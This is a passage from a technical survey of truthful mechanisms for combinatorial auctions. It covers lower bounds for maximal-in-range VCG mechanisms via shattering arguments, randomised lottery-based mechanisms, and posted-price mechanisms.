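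In his thesis, Buchfuhrer questions the model behind such results, in which the mechanism must do all the computing from written descriptions of the valuations. Real bidders can presumably do some computing themselves, so he studies mechanisms that can use some of their computational abilities. For certain allocation problems, this allows better VCG-based mechanisms than the standard model does, but for others he proves limits as strong as those in the standard model.

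### Amplifying a small difficulty

For a fixed number n of capped additive bidders, the best achievable ratio rises from arbitrarily close to 1 when the bidders are honest to n under VCG payments. Dughmi and colleagues showed that this jump is not specific to caps. Their amplification theorem applies when n is fixed and the valuations come from a class for which it is NP-hard to approximate the two-bidder optimum within some constant factor above 1. No polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism then achieves a ratio of n − ε for any constant ε > 0, unless NP is contained in P/poly. For two bidders, the limit becomes 2 even if the hardness for honest bidders begins at a ratio of 1.001.

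The class must be what they call regular:

- In every valuation, the empty set is worth 0 and extra items never reduce the value.
- The class contains the valuation of a single item at 1.
- Multiplying a valuation by a constant, including 0, gives another valuation in the class.
- If two valuations concern separate sets of items, their sum is also in the class.
- Renaming the items never takes a valuation out of the class.

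These conditions ensure that the class contains the valuations in the random auctions, where each item is worth 1 or 0, and that we can embed a small auction in a larger one by adding worthless items. Submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations all form regular classes, but Buchfuhrer and Umans' bound also covers them because they contain the capped additive valuations. Unlike that bound, the theorem applies to coverage valuations, in which each item covers part of some territory and a set is worth the total area it covers. This class does not contain every capped additive valuation. For example, if three items are worth 1 each with a cap of 2, any two of them are worth 2, so their areas do not overlap, and all three together would have to be worth 3 instead of 2.

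The proof again begins with the random auctions. A ratio below n forces the range to divide some set of r items, where r is a constant fraction of m, in at least (1 + ε)^r ways for some ε > 0. A version of Sauer's lemma for several recipients then applies. In Daniely and colleagues' formulation, suppose that the range can choose freely between two possible recipients for each of at most d items at once, where the two recipients may differ from item to item. The number of ways in which it divides the r items is then at most

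Σ C(r, i) · (n(n − 1)/2)^i, summed over i from 0 to d.

With n = 2 this is the count in Sauer's original lemma. For the sum to reach (1 + ε)^r, d must be at least a constant fraction of r. There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs of bidders, so one pair supplies the two recipients for a constant fraction of these d items, and the range shatters those items between them. If all the other bidders value everything at 0, the mechanism finds the exact optimum of a two-bidder auction whose size is a constant fraction of m. (More generally, a ratio below n/(q − 1) forces the range to shatter a constant fraction of the items among q bidders.)

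For ordinary ranges, this argument requires only that solving the two-bidder problem exactly is NP-hard. Dughmi and colleagues use the stronger assumption that no approximation scheme exists to extend the theorem to mechanisms that may cancel the chosen allocation at random.

Capped additive valuations are not a regular class, because a bidder with separate caps for cameras and phones has two caps and the class allows only one. Dughmi and colleagues prove the limit of n for them separately. Valuations of identical items are not regular either, because adding valuations for two separate groups of items can make it matter which group an item comes from. The amplification theorem therefore does not conflict with the ranges for identical items that achieve ratios below 2.

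## Nearly exact limits on communication

For submodular bidders who may exchange polynomially many bits, Dobzinski and Nisan had shown that the best ratio of maximal-in-range mechanisms lies between m^(1/6) and √m. For general valuations, the best known mechanism had a ratio of order m/√log m, and the only known lower bound was the one of order √m that applies even when bidders are honest. Daniely and colleagues narrowed both gaps in 2015, and Qiu and Weinberg almost closed them in 2024. Both proofs rely on shattering, but they bound communication instead of running time, so they need no assumption such as P ≠ NP.

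### A separate list of bidders for each item

A range shatters a set of items in the ordinary sense if it includes every way of dividing them among one fixed group of bidders. Daniely and colleagues say that a range q-shatters a set of items if each item has its own list of q bidders, and the range includes every way of giving each item to a bidder on its list.

Their counting lemma generalises Sauer's. If a range q-shatters no set of more than d items, it can divide r items among n bidders, with nothing left unsold, in at most

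Σ C(r, i) · (q − 1)^(r−i) · C(n, q)^i, summed over i from 0 to d,

different ways. The powers of q − 1 are there because a range that allows each item q − 1 recipients contains (q − 1)^r allocations and q-shatters nothing.

The proof is by induction on the number of items. We set aside one item, e, and consider how the range divides the others. For some of these divisions, e can go to at most q − 1 bidders, so restoring e multiplies the number of such divisions by at most q − 1. For the rest, e can go to every bidder on some list of q. The divisions that allow all q bidders on a given list can q-shatter at most d − 1 items, because otherwise adding e would give a q-shattered set of d + 1 items. There are C(n, q) possible lists, and adding the two contributions gives the formula.

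With q = 2, the lemma gives a short proof of a better bound for submodular bidders. Suppose a mechanism for n bidders has a ratio of at most n/3. Buchfuhrer and colleagues had used Dobzinski and Nisan's random additive auctions to show that the range of such a mechanism must divide some set of items in at least 2^(m/n) ways. By the counting lemma, the range 2-shatters a set of order m/(n log m) items. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of bidders, so some pair is the list for order m/(n³ log m) of these items, and the range shatters those items between the two bidders in the ordinary sense. If all other bidders value everything at 0, the mechanism must find the exact optimum for these two submodular bidders, which takes communication exponential in the number of shattered items.

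With polynomial communication, that number can be at most of order log m. A ratio of n/3 is therefore out of reach until n is of order m^(1/3)/log^(2/3) m, and the ratio in larger auctions must be at least of this order too. (Daniely and colleagues state the bound as m^(1/3−ε) for any ε > 0. The form with logarithms is Qiu and Weinberg's.)

Daniely and colleagues show that, for general valuations, a ratio of m^(1−ε) requires exponential communication. They divide the items at random among m^(1−3ε/4) bidders, each of whom values her own m^(3ε/4) items together at 1 and any set that lacks one of them at 0. A mechanism with a ratio of m^(1−ε) must satisfy at least m^(ε/4) of these bidders. By pigeonhole, it satisfies the same group of this size for a large enough fraction of the divisions that the counting lemma gives a set of nearly m^(3ε/4) items that the range shatters among the whole group.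 Qiu and Weinberg give the sharper form of this bound as m/log² m. It also holds if the seller has d copies of every item, for any constant d, and each bidder wants at most one copy.

Two shattered bidders are enough for a bound on communication, but the larger group also gives a bound on running time. Finding the best allocation is easy for a constant number of single-minded bidders, but for many it is the NP-hard problem of packing as many disjoint sets as possible. So unless NP is contained in P/poly, no polynomial-time maximal-in-range mechanism for single-minded bidders can achieve a ratio of m^(1−ε). A greedy algorithm with a different payment rule is truthful for these bidders and achieves a ratio of √m.

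### Where full shattering runs out

According to Qiu and Weinberg, the best bound for submodular bidders that a proof can reach by shattering items among a fixed group of bidders is m^(1/3), perhaps up to logarithmic factors. The argument above loses a factor of n² in narrowing to a single pair of bidders. The 2-shattered set has only about m/n items, so once n exceeds m^(1/3) there are more pairs than items, and it is possible that no pair shares more than a few items.

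A range can exploit this, as in the following example. Suppose there are a million items and 200 bidders. The designer bundles the items into 5,000 chunks of 200 and allows each chunk to go to either of two randomly chosen bidders. In a random additive auction, where each item has one random bidder who wants it, each of a chunk's two bidders wants about one of its items on average, and the bidder who wants more of them wants about 1.5 on average. The mechanism therefore achieves a welfare of about 7,600, while a fixed allocation averages 5,000. But there are 19,900 pairs of bidders, so most pairs share no chunk and hardly any share more than four. The range therefore shatters almost nothing between any two bidders, even though it 2-shatters 5,000 items, one from each chunk.

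Qiu and Weinberg prove only partial shattering where full shattering would weaken their bounds too much. For general valuations, full shattering doesn't weaken the bound, because they can arrange for the same two bidders to share many items.

### General valuations

Suppose a maximal-in-range mechanism has a ratio of at most m/γ, where γ is even and at least a large multiple of log m. Take n = 2m/γ bidders and divide the items at random into n sets of γ/2 items, one for each bidder. Each bidder values every set that contains her assigned set at 1 and every other set at 0. The optimal welfare is 2m/γ, so the mechanism must satisfy at least two bidders.

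There are fewer than m² pairs of bidders, so the mechanism satisfies some fixed pair, Red and Green, in at least a fraction 1/m² of all possible divisions. Now sort the divisions by the set R of γ items that Red and Green want between them. For at least one R, the mechanism satisfies both in at least a fraction 1/m² of the corresponding divisions. Red is equally likely to want any half of R, and Green wants the other half. The range therefore splits R between the two in at least

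C(γ, γ/2)/m²

different ways. This number is exponential in γ, because C(γ, γ/2) is almost 2^γ and m² is much smaller. By Sauer's lemma, the range shatters a constant fraction of R between Red and Green.

The equal splits of the shattered items form an intersecting family, so Red and Green need 2^(cγ) bits for some constant c > 0, by Dobzinski and Nisan's reduction from set disjointness. If we rescale γ by a constant, this shows that a mechanism limited to 2^γ bits has a ratio of at least order m/γ. The many-partitions mechanism achieves a ratio of this order.

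With 1,000 items and γ = 100, for example, there are 20 bidders who each want 50 items, and a mechanism with a ratio of 10 must satisfy two of them. There are only 190 pairs of bidders, so for some pair and some set of 100 items, the range contains at least 5 × 10²⁶ of the 10²⁹ equal splits. By Sauer's lemma, the range shatters at least 33 of these items. Any 32 of those have about 600 million equal splits, so Red and Green need about 600 million bits in the worst case.

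### Bidders as vertices, items as edges

Submodular bidders cannot value a bundle of 50 items only as a whole, so the hard auctions for them are again the random additive ones, which force only 2-shattering. Let n = 3√(m/γ), and suppose the approximation ratio is at most √(m/γ), which is n/3. The range then divides some set in at least 2^(√(mγ)/3) ways, and the counting lemma gives a 2-shattered set of s items, with s of order √(mγ)/log(m/γ). This makes s/n, the number of 2-shattered items per bidder, of order γ/log(m/γ).

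Qiu and Weinberg keep all the bidders instead of looking for one pair that shares many items. They draw a graph in which each bidder is a vertex and each 2-shattered item is an edge between the two bidders on its list. An allocation gives each edge to one of its endpoints.

The aim is to find many allocations that cannot be mixed. Each bidder may choose one of these allocations and claim her share in it, and unless all of them choose the same one, two bidders must claim the same item. The smallest example has three bidders and three items, with a on the list of Red and Green, b on the list of Green and Blue, and c on the list of Blue and Red:

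| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation 1 | a | b | c |
| Allocation 2 | c | a | b |

If Red follows allocation 2 and Green follows allocation 1, Red claims c and Green claims b, which do not conflict. But Blue must then claim either c, which Red has, or b, which Green has. The other mixtures fail similarly. Dobzinski and Nisan's intersecting families require two particular bidders to clash in every mixture, which is impossible here because Red and Green share only one item. In Qiu and Weinberg's construction, the clash may occur anywhere in the graph.

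### Choosing allocations at random

We draw z allocations by tossing a fair coin for each item in each allocation to decide which end of the item's edge receives it. We then divide the bidders into groups, each following a different allocation. Two bidders in the same group never claim the same item, but the two ends of an edge between groups both claim its item with probability 1/4. If C edges run between groups, the probability that no item is claimed twice is therefore (3/4)^C.

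This probability is small only if C is large, so the graph must not contain bidders who are barely connected to the rest. We remove these weak connections in rounds. In each round, we find a connected part that disconnects when we delete fewer than s/n edges, and we delete those edges. Each round increases the number of parts by one, so there are at most n − 1 rounds, which remove fewer than s edges in total. Some part therefore still has an edge, and any division of its bidders into groups cuts at least s/n edges. In the example with 200 bidders and 5,000 chunks, this guarantees a part in which every division cuts at least 25 edges.

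There are a huge number of ways to divide the bidders, but only a small share of them cut few edges. Suppose the smallest cut of a graph with n vertices has λ edges, and we repeatedly merge the ends of a randomly chosen edge until 2c vertices remain. Every vertex has at least λ edges throughout, so if a given division cuts at most cλ edges, the probability that none of them is merged is at least n^(−2c). The remaining 2c vertices can be divided into a given number of groups in at most n^(2c) ways, so the original graph has at most n^(4c) such divisions. Divisions that cut more edges are more numerous, but their shares are far less likely to fit together.

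If s/n is at least a large multiple of log s, these probabilities add up to less than 1 even when z is exponential in s/n. Some choice of z allocations therefore allows no mixture.

### Mild desires

The z allocations let the bidders solve a version of set disjointness with many players. Each bidder in the well-connected part holds a string of z bits, and together they must determine whether there is a position where every string has a 1. This takes a number of bits proportional to z, because it is the ordinary two-player problem when all but two of the strings are all 1s. A bidder in the well-connected part wants her share of the k-th allocation if her k-th bit is 1. Bidders outside that part want their shares of all z allocations.

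To keep the bidders submodular, Qiu and Weinberg give them "mild-desires" valuations. Suppose bidder i receives the same number of items, aᵢ, in all z allocations. She ignores items outside the 2-shattered set, and values a set S of the others at

- 2|S|, if S has fewer than aᵢ items,
- 2aᵢ, if S has exactly aᵢ items and she wants it,
- 2aᵢ − 1, if S has exactly aᵢ items and she does not want it, and
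- 2aᵢ, if S has more than aᵢ items.

The first aᵢ − 1 items add 2 each. The next item adds 2 if it completes a wanted set. Otherwise it adds 1, and one further item adds the missing 1. An item therefore never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it.

The numbers aᵢ add up to s, so welfare can reach 2s only if every bidder is satisfied. Any aᵢ + 1 items would satisfy bidder i, but would leave some other bidder with too few, so each bidder i must receive a wanted set of exactly aᵢ items. Because the allocations cannot be mixed, all the bidders in the well-connected part receive their shares of the same allocation, and their strings all have a 1 at that allocation's position. No items are left over, so these valuations work without the repeated halving that Dobzinski and Nisan used.

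The number of items a bidder gets from the coin tosses varies. This would not matter for XOS bidders, but for submodular bidders Qiu and Weinberg restrict the draw to allocations with the same list of share sizes. There are at most (s + 1)^n such lists, so the most common one accounts for at least 2^((1−ε)s) of the 2^s allocations, where ε is a small constant. With this restriction, the items are no longer assigned independently. For instance, once a bidder has her aᵢ items, her remaining edges must all go to her neighbours.

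To deal with this, the proof also deletes a cut if one assignment of its items is too common among the remaining allocations. These deletions cannot remove the whole graph, because the family would then have had fewer than 2^((1−ε)s) members to begin with. In the part that survives, any particular assignment of C cut items has probability at most 2^(−0.96C), compared with 2^(−C) for independent coin tosses. The probability that mixed shares fit together rises only from 0.75^C to less than 0.8^C, which is small enough for the rest of the argument to hold.

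A maximal-in-range mechanism with a ratio of √(m/γ) for submodular bidders therefore needs communication exponential in s/n, which is of order γ/log(m/γ). Equivalently, with at most 2^γ bits of communication, the ratio is at least of order √(m/(γ log(m/γ))) if the number of bidders is at least of order √(m/γ). Like the earlier bounds from set disjointness, this bound applies to randomised protocols for finding the best allocation in the range.

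### Upper and lower bounds side by side

The table gives the order of each bound. The rows for submodular valuations also apply to XOS and subadditive ones.

| Valuations and budget | Lower bound, 2015 | Lower bound, 2024 | Best mechanism | Best before 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, polynomial | m/log² m | m/log m | m/log m | m/√log m |
| General, 2^γ bits | m/(γ log m) | m/γ | m/γ | m/√γ |
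| Submodular, polynomial | m^(1/3)/log^(2/3) m | √m/log m | √(m/log m) | √m |
| Submodular, 2^γ bits | (m/(γ log m))^(1/3) | √(m/(γ log(m/γ))) | √(m/γ) | √(m log(m/γ)/γ) |

For general valuations, the limit and the best mechanism agree up to a constant factor at every budget. For submodular valuations, they differ by a factor of order √log(m/γ), which is at most √log m and becomes a constant when γ is a constant fraction of m. With a million items, √log₂ m is about 4.5, no larger than the constants routinely ignored in such proofs. The matching mechanism, which asks each bidder m + 1 questions, is therefore nearly as good as any maximal-in-range mechanism with polynomial communication.

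### The last logarithm

The missing factor comes from the counting lemma. The range contains at least 2^(√(mγ)/3) allocations, but the lemma gives a 2-shattered set of only about √(mγ)/log(m/γ) items. Matching the mechanism would require a lower bound with order γ such items per bidder instead of γ/log(m/γ).

Qiu and Weinberg show that a sharper lemma could not supply them. They construct another maximal-in-range mechanism for XOS bidders with a ratio of order √(m/γ), whose range does not 2-shatter order γ items per bidder for any group of bidders. As usual, one bidder can receive everything, which handles bidders with very large shares in the optimal allocation. Bidders with small shares can each receive up to γ/log(m/γ) single items.

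For the bidders in between, the designer scatters the items at random over about √(mγ) chunks and merges some into larger ones. Each bidder may receive up to γ/log(m/γ) chunks, with larger chunks for bidders with larger optimal shares. An average chunk contains few of the items a given bidder needs, but there are so many chunks that enough of them contain far more than the average. The designer repeats the construction for every rough profile of share sizes. The number of 2-shattered items per bidder stays on the order of γ/log(m/γ) because a bidder can combine only that many chunks.

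The difficulty of a problem that Qiu and Weinberg call collection disjointness determines whether such a range is as hard to search as its budget suggests. There are n bidders and nh items, and each bidder has a list of acceptable sets of h items. The problem is to decide whether every bidder can receive a set from her list. The bidders can solve it by announcing their lists, which takes 2^(O(h log n)) bits. Even two bidders need communication exponential in h, but nobody knows whether the factor of log n in the exponent is necessary. Qiu and Weinberg suspect that it is, and proving this would be a necessary step towards a better lower bound for all maximal-in-range mechanisms.

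The paper's method fails on this problem. Suppose we draw z random allocations that each give every one of the n bidders h items. There are about zⁿ ways to combine them by taking each bidder's bundle from one of the allocations, and each combination avoids giving any item to two bidders with probability roughly e^(−hn). Once z exceeds about e^h, some combinations will be valid allocations, so the method cannot produce a bound with the extra factor of log n in the exponent.

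Another approach is to fix the lists of all but two bidders and consider the sets of 2h items that these bidders could leave over. If there are many such sets, and any two share fewer than h items, the last two bidders can use them to encode set disjointness. Suitable lists are hard to find. If each list has about e^h random sets, the other bidders usually cannot all be satisfied, so no set is left over for the last two. If each list has about e^(2h) random sets, almost every set of 2h items can be left over, and these sets overlap far too much.

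A better mechanism might instead close the gap, but Qiu and Weinberg prove that such a mechanism would have to be unlike any earlier one. All the maximal-in-range mechanisms in the table can run in a single round, in which every bidder answers a fixed list of value queries without hearing from the others. No protocol that uses only value queries can improve on order √(m/γ), and neither can any protocol in which all bidders send their messages at once.

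The proof for one-round protocols again starts from n = 3√(m/γ) bidders and a range of at least 2^(√(mγ)/3) allocations. At least one bidder must therefore have 2^(γ/9) or more different possible shares, many of them the same size. If her message is too short to describe which of these same-size shares she wants, she sends the same message for two different selections. The other bidders may have valuations that make the best allocation depend on which selection she made, and they cannot ask her because all bidders send their messages at the same time. A mechanism that beats √(m/γ) would therefore need several rounds, with questions that depend on earlier answers.

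## What randomisation adds

Randomisation gives the designer two ways around the limits on maximal-in-range mechanisms. She can include lotteries over allocations in the range, or abandon VCG payments and sell at posted prices that depend partly on chance. The two approaches give bidders different guarantees.

A randomised mechanism is *universally truthful* if it amounts to a random choice among deterministic truthful mechanisms. Bidding honestly is then best whatever the random choice, even for a bidder who knows it before bidding. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if bidding honestly maximises each bidder's expected utility over the mechanism's random choices. This weaker property is enough for bidders who care only about their average gain and cannot predict those choices.

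### Drawing the range at random

The simplest way to use randomness is to draw the range at random and then run a maximal-in-range mechanism. The result is universally truthful, but the known limits still apply. No mixture of easily searched ranges can do better than these limits on Dobzinski and Nisan's random additive auctions, and Dughmi and colleagues show that the limits on running time hold too. Their argument follows Leonard Adleman's proof that polynomial-size circuits don't need randomness.

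Suppose that a random range achieves an expected ratio of α on every input. Since welfare never exceeds the optimum, a single draw reaches a fraction (1 − δ)/α of the optimum with probability at least δ/α. If an input takes b bits to write down, there are at most 2^b inputs, and the probability that bα/δ independent draws all fail on a given input is at most e^(−b). Some fixed list of bα/δ ranges therefore contains a good range for every input. Optimising over each range on the list and keeping the best result is the same as optimising over their union, which is an ordinary maximal-in-range mechanism with almost the same ratio. Finding the list may be hard, but a polynomial-size circuit can contain it, and the limits for capped additive and other bidders apply to such circuits.

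### Ranges made of lotteries

A lottery is a probability distribution over allocations. A mechanism is *maximal in distributional range* if it chooses, from a fixed set of lotteries, the one with the highest expected welfare according to the reports, then draws an allocation from that lottery. Dobzinski and Dughmi introduced the term in *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design*.

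The VCG proof carries over with expected values in place of values. Let vᵢ(D) be bidder i's expected value under a lottery D, and W₋ᵢ(D) the others' expected total. If i pays hᵢ − W₋ᵢ(D) on average, where hᵢ does not depend on her report, her expected utility is vᵢ(D) + W₋ᵢ(D) − hᵢ. If she reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the lottery in its range that maximises vᵢ(D) + W₋ᵢ(D). A lie can only lead to another lottery in the same range, so it cannot raise her expected utility, and the mechanism is truthful in expectation.

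If a bidder is charged her expected payment regardless of the random draw, she may pay and receive nothing. Lavi and Swamy, in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming*, avoid this by making the payment proportional to the reported value of what she receives. Her expected payment stays the same, and if she bids honestly, she never pays more than what she receives is worth to her.

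In a small example of what lotteries can add, two bidders compete for 100 identical items, and every non-zero value lies between 1 and 100. If the range contains only fixed allocations, achieving a ratio below 2 can take 198 value queries. A randomised mechanism can keep every complete split in its range but cancel the sale with probability 1/3 whenever both quantities are odd. Its ratio is at most 1.5, because every split goes ahead with probability at least 2/3.

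The auctioneer asks each bidder about the 50 even quantities. She needs to ask Red about an odd quantity a only if Red's value for a + 1 items is more than 1.5 times her value for a − 1. Otherwise, moving one item from Red to Green lowers Red's value by at most a third and removes the risk of cancellation, so an even split is at least as good. Red's value can rise from zero once, and can then grow by more than half at most 11 times before it passes 100. At most 12 odd quantities therefore matter for each bidder, so 62 questions per bidder, or 124 in total, are enough.

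The mechanism is truthful in expectation but not universally truthful. Suppose Red needs 33 items, worth 60 to her, and Green needs 67, worth 50. Every even split serves at most one of them. The split (33, 67) has an expected welfare of 73.3, so the mechanism chooses it, and Red pays 25 if the sale goes ahead. Her expected utility is 23.3. But if Red knew that the coins would cancel this sale, she would claim to need 34 items, which she would then receive for certain at a price of 50, gaining 10. A very cautious bidder might tell the same lie even without knowing how the coins would land.

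### Identical items at almost full welfare

The example still requires a question about every even quantity. Dobzinski and Dughmi remove most of these questions by treating every power of 2 in the same way. For each allocation, let 2^t be the largest power of 2 that divides every bidder's quantity. The sale goes ahead with probability

(1 − ε)(1 + 2δ)^t, where δ = ln(1/(1 − ε)) / (2 log₂ m + 2),

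or one further factor of 1 + 2δ if a single bidder receives everything. These probabilities never exceed 1. With about a million items and ε = 0.1, they start at 0.9 and rise by half a per cent with each power of 2. Every allocation goes ahead with probability at least 1 − ε, so the ratio is at most 1/(1 − ε).

The best lottery is easy to find because it uses only quantities near a bidder's *breakpoints*, the multiples of 2^t at which her value first reaches each successive power of 1 + δ (up to a constant factor). Suppose some bidder in the best lottery holds more than n steps of 2^t above her last breakpoint. Cutting every bidder back to her last breakpoint reduces values by a factor of at most 1 + δ. This frees enough items to give one more step to every bidder who now holds an odd number of steps. All quantities are then multiples of 2^(t+1), so the probability of a sale rises by a factor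 of at least 1 + 2δ. This more than makes up for the loss, so the original lottery was not the best.

When there are few bidders, the auctioneer finds the breakpoints by binary search and tries all combinations of nearby quantities. When there are many, she arranges them in a binary tree. She merges each pair into a "meta-bidder", whose value for k items is the best expected welfare the pair can get from k items under such lotteries, then merges the meta-bidders in pairs, and so on. A cancellation at any node takes the items away from everyone below it. The tree has log₂ n levels, so if the cancellation risk at each level is about ε/log₂ n, every bidder keeps her share with probability at least 1 − ε. Ignoring breakpoints of negligible value makes the running time polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε.

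For identical items, no range of fixed allocations achieves an approximation ratio below 2 without exponential communication, so lotteries remove the whole loss that VCG payments had caused. Vöcking (2012), in *A Universally-Truthful Approximation Scheme for Multi-Unit Auctions*, later achieved ratios arbitrarily close to 1 in polynomial time with a universally truthful mechanism too. Requiring universal truthfulness can still worsen the achievable ratio. Dobzinski and Dughmi prove this for a deliberately artificial variant with two bidders whose values strictly increase with quantity. The seller must either sell nothing or sell every item, with at least one going to each bidder. In this variant, universally truthful mechanisms with polynomial communication cannot guarantee a ratio below 2, but the lottery scheme still comes arbitrarily close to 1.

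These lotteries use chance only to cancel a sale. Cancellation alone helps little when the items differ, because Dughmi and colleagues' amplification theorem also covers such lotteries. Better approximation ratios require lotteries that mix several allocations.

### Scaling down a fractional solution

Lavi and Swamy obtain such lotteries from linear programming. Imagine that a bidder could receive a fraction of a set, with a proportional fraction of its value. The auctioneer assigns fractions so that no item is used more than once in total and no bidder receives more than one whole set. Maximising welfare under these constraints is a linear programme, which she can solve efficiently for many kinds of bid, and VCG payments make bidders honest because the solution is exact. The remaining task is to turn the fractions into real allocations without disturbing the incentives:

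1. Find a number α such that, for all valuations, fractional welfare is at most α times the best welfare of a real allocation, and an algorithm that always achieves at least 1/α of the fractional optimum.
2. Divide every fraction in the solution by α.
3. Use the algorithm to write the scaled solution as a weighted average of polynomially many real allocations.
4. Draw one of these allocations with its weight as the probability, and divide the VCG payments by α as well.

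Step 3 is always possible. If the scaled solution were not an average of real allocations, some assignment of values to sets would make it worth more than every real allocation, which contradicts the choice of α. (Negative values do not matter, since the auctioneer can withhold a set.) Each bidder's expected utility is 1/α of her utility in the fractional auction, so truthful bidding still maximises her expected utility. The fixed range consists of all fractional solutions scaled down by α.

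Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, and everyone knows which pair each bidder wants. Red values a and b together at 10, Green values b and c at 9, and Blue values a and c at 8. Only one bidder can win because any two pairs share an item, but the fractional optimum gives each bidder half of her pair, for a welfare of 13.5. Since α is 1.5, the lottery gives each bidder her pair with probability 1/3. In the fractional optimum, the other two get 8.5 with Red present and would get 9 without her, so her fractional payment is 0.5. Dividing by α gives an expected payment of 1/3, so she pays 1 when she wins.

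The expected welfare is 9, compared with 10 from choosing Red. Because the method is general, it scales down even the solutions that need no rounding. If Green and Blue valued their pairs at only 1, the fractional optimum would give Red her whole pair, but the mechanism would still withhold it a third of the time.

Randomisation can greatly improve the approximation ratio in large auctions. For general valuations the ratio is of order √m, the same as when bidders are assumed to be honest, while ranges of fixed allocations cannot get below order m/log m with polynomial communication. If the seller has B copies of each item, the ratio falls to order m^(1/(B+1)), and it comes arbitrarily close to 1 when B is a large enough multiple of log m. Bidders whose valuations are too long to write down can answer demand queries instead, but honesty is then guaranteed to be a bidder's best strategy only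 if the others are honest too. The method can never beat α, which is 2 for identical items, so Dobzinski and Dughmi needed lotteries tailored to that problem to do better.

### Rounding that keeps the problem easy

Many approximation algorithms solve a relaxed problem that allows fractions, then round the solution at random. The rounding usually spoils truthfulness, because the best fractional solution need not lead to the best lottery. The mechanism in *From Convex Optimization to Randomized Mechanisms* (Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan, 2011) instead finds the fractional solution whose rounded version has the highest expected welfare. Its range is the set of lotteries that the rounding can produce, so it is maximal in distributional range.

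Finding the best lottery is hard for most rounding schemes. If a scheme leaves whole-number solutions unchanged, the best lottery is as good as the best allocation, and finding it solves the original problem. A scheme that makes the search easier must therefore alter even optimal whole-number solutions. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan call a scheme *convex* if the expected welfare after rounding is a concave function of the fractions. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, and standard methods of convex optimisation can find it.

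For auctions, they use a scheme that gives item j to bidder i with probability 1 − e^(−xᵢⱼ), where xᵢⱼ is i's fraction of j. The probabilities for one item add up to at most 1, because each is at most xᵢⱼ. Coverage valuations make the expected welfare concave. If a point of the territory lies in the areas of several items, bidder i covers it with probability

1 − e^(−s), where s is the sum of her fractions of those items,

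and this function is concave. Averaging over all points gives her expected value. Under ordinary rounding, which assigns each item with probability xᵢⱼ, the corresponding expression is not concave.

If the fractional solution is the optimal allocation, each bidder keeps each item of her share with probability 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, independently of her other items. Because of diminishing returns, she keeps at least this fraction of her value on average, so the ratio is at most e/(e−1), or about 1.58. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do better for coverage valuations, even with honest bidders. The ratio does not grow with the number of bidders, n, whereas ranges of fixed allocations cannot achieve a ratio better than n.

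The mechanism also works for weighted sums of matroid rank functions, a subclass of submodular valuations that includes coverage. (A matroid rank function gives the size of a set's largest independent subset, where independence generalises the absence of loops among network links.) The mechanism needs answers to *lottery-value queries*, which ask for a bidder's exact expected value for a random set that contains each item independently with a given probability. An auctioneer can compute these answers for explicit coverage valuations, but can only estimate them by sampling when limited to ordinary value queries, which makes the mechanism approximately truthful. *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011) describes the framework as a generalisation of Lavi and Swamy's, and uses it to reach the same ratio when the bidders share one set of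 projects.

### What value queries rule out

If bidders are assumed to be honest, algorithms can achieve a ratio of e/(e−1), a result shown first for coverage valuations and later for all submodular ones. *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dughmi and Vondrák, 2011) shows that truthful mechanisms cannot match this ratio for all submodular valuations. For some constants ε, γ > 0, no mechanism for submodular bidders that uses polynomially many value queries achieves a ratio better than m^γ, even if honest bidding only has to give a bidder a fraction 1 − ε of the best expected utility they could get. The result covers all mechanisms that are truthful in expectation, whether or not they use VCG payments, but γ may be small.

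The proof begins with a valuation for which the rounding scheme fails. Divide the items into two equal halves, and let a bidder get her full value of 1 once she has at least half the items of either half. More precisely, if she has fractions y and z of the two halves, her value is

1 − max(1 − 2y, 0) · max(1 − 2z, 0).

If the fractional solution gives the bidder all of the first half of the items, the rounding leaves her with about 63 per cent of that half, which is worth 1. Giving her all of the second half is equally good. But the average of these two solutions leaves her with about 39 per cent of each half, which is worth only 0.955, so her expected value is not concave. Dughmi and Vondrák modify the valuation slightly so that value queries almost never reveal which item belongs to which half. The auctioneer can then find only balanced solutions and misses the better ones.

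Dughmi and Vondrák nest the construction to turn this gap of under five per cent into a power of m. At the lowest level, the bidder wants a small hidden set, and a good approximation ratio guarantees that some available lottery gives her a fair part of it. At the next level, this set is one half of a larger one. The best lottery for the larger set must be worth at least as much to the bidder as the earlier one, but the mechanism cannot tell the halves apart, so the lottery has to be denser than an even spread of the same items. The excess grows by a constant factor at every level until the lottery would have to hand out more items than allowed, which completes the argument for public projects. For auctions, they hold the other bidders' reports fixed, so that one bidder faces a menu of lotteries with fixed prices, and rescale her valuation to remove the effect of the prices.

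The theorem covers neither lottery-value queries nor demand queries. Dughmi and Vondrák note, however, that a good mechanism using lottery-value queries would have to be very sensitive to errors in the answers, since otherwise sampling could replace these queries and contradict the theorem. In *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010), Dobzinski proved a stronger limit for universally truthful mechanisms that use value queries, which cannot beat a ratio of m^(1/2−ε) for any ε > 0. The far smaller ratios below depend on demand queries, which ask bidders what they would buy.

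### Posted prices

In a posted-price mechanism, the seller sets a price for each item, and the bidders arrive one at a time. Each buys her favourite set from the items that remain, which takes one demand query per bidder. A bidder has no reason to lie, because her answer cannot affect the prices she faces. If the seller draws the prices or the order of arrival at random, the mechanism is universally truthful.

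Such a mechanism is not VCG-based. If a television costs 5 and the first bidder values it at 6, she buys it even if a later bidder values it at 100. The mechanism therefore does not always choose the best allocation in its range, so none of the lower bounds for maximal-in-range mechanisms applies to it.

For XOS bidders, including submodular ones, there are item prices that guarantee at least half the optimal welfare. In an optimal allocation, the value of each bidder's share is a sum of item values from one of her additive valuations. Call these values the supporting prices, and suppose the seller charges half of each. If an item is sold, it raises half its supporting price in revenue. If it stays unsold, the bidder who receives it in the optimal allocation could have bought it for a gain of the same amount. Welfare is revenue plus the bidders' utilities, so it is at least half the optimum.

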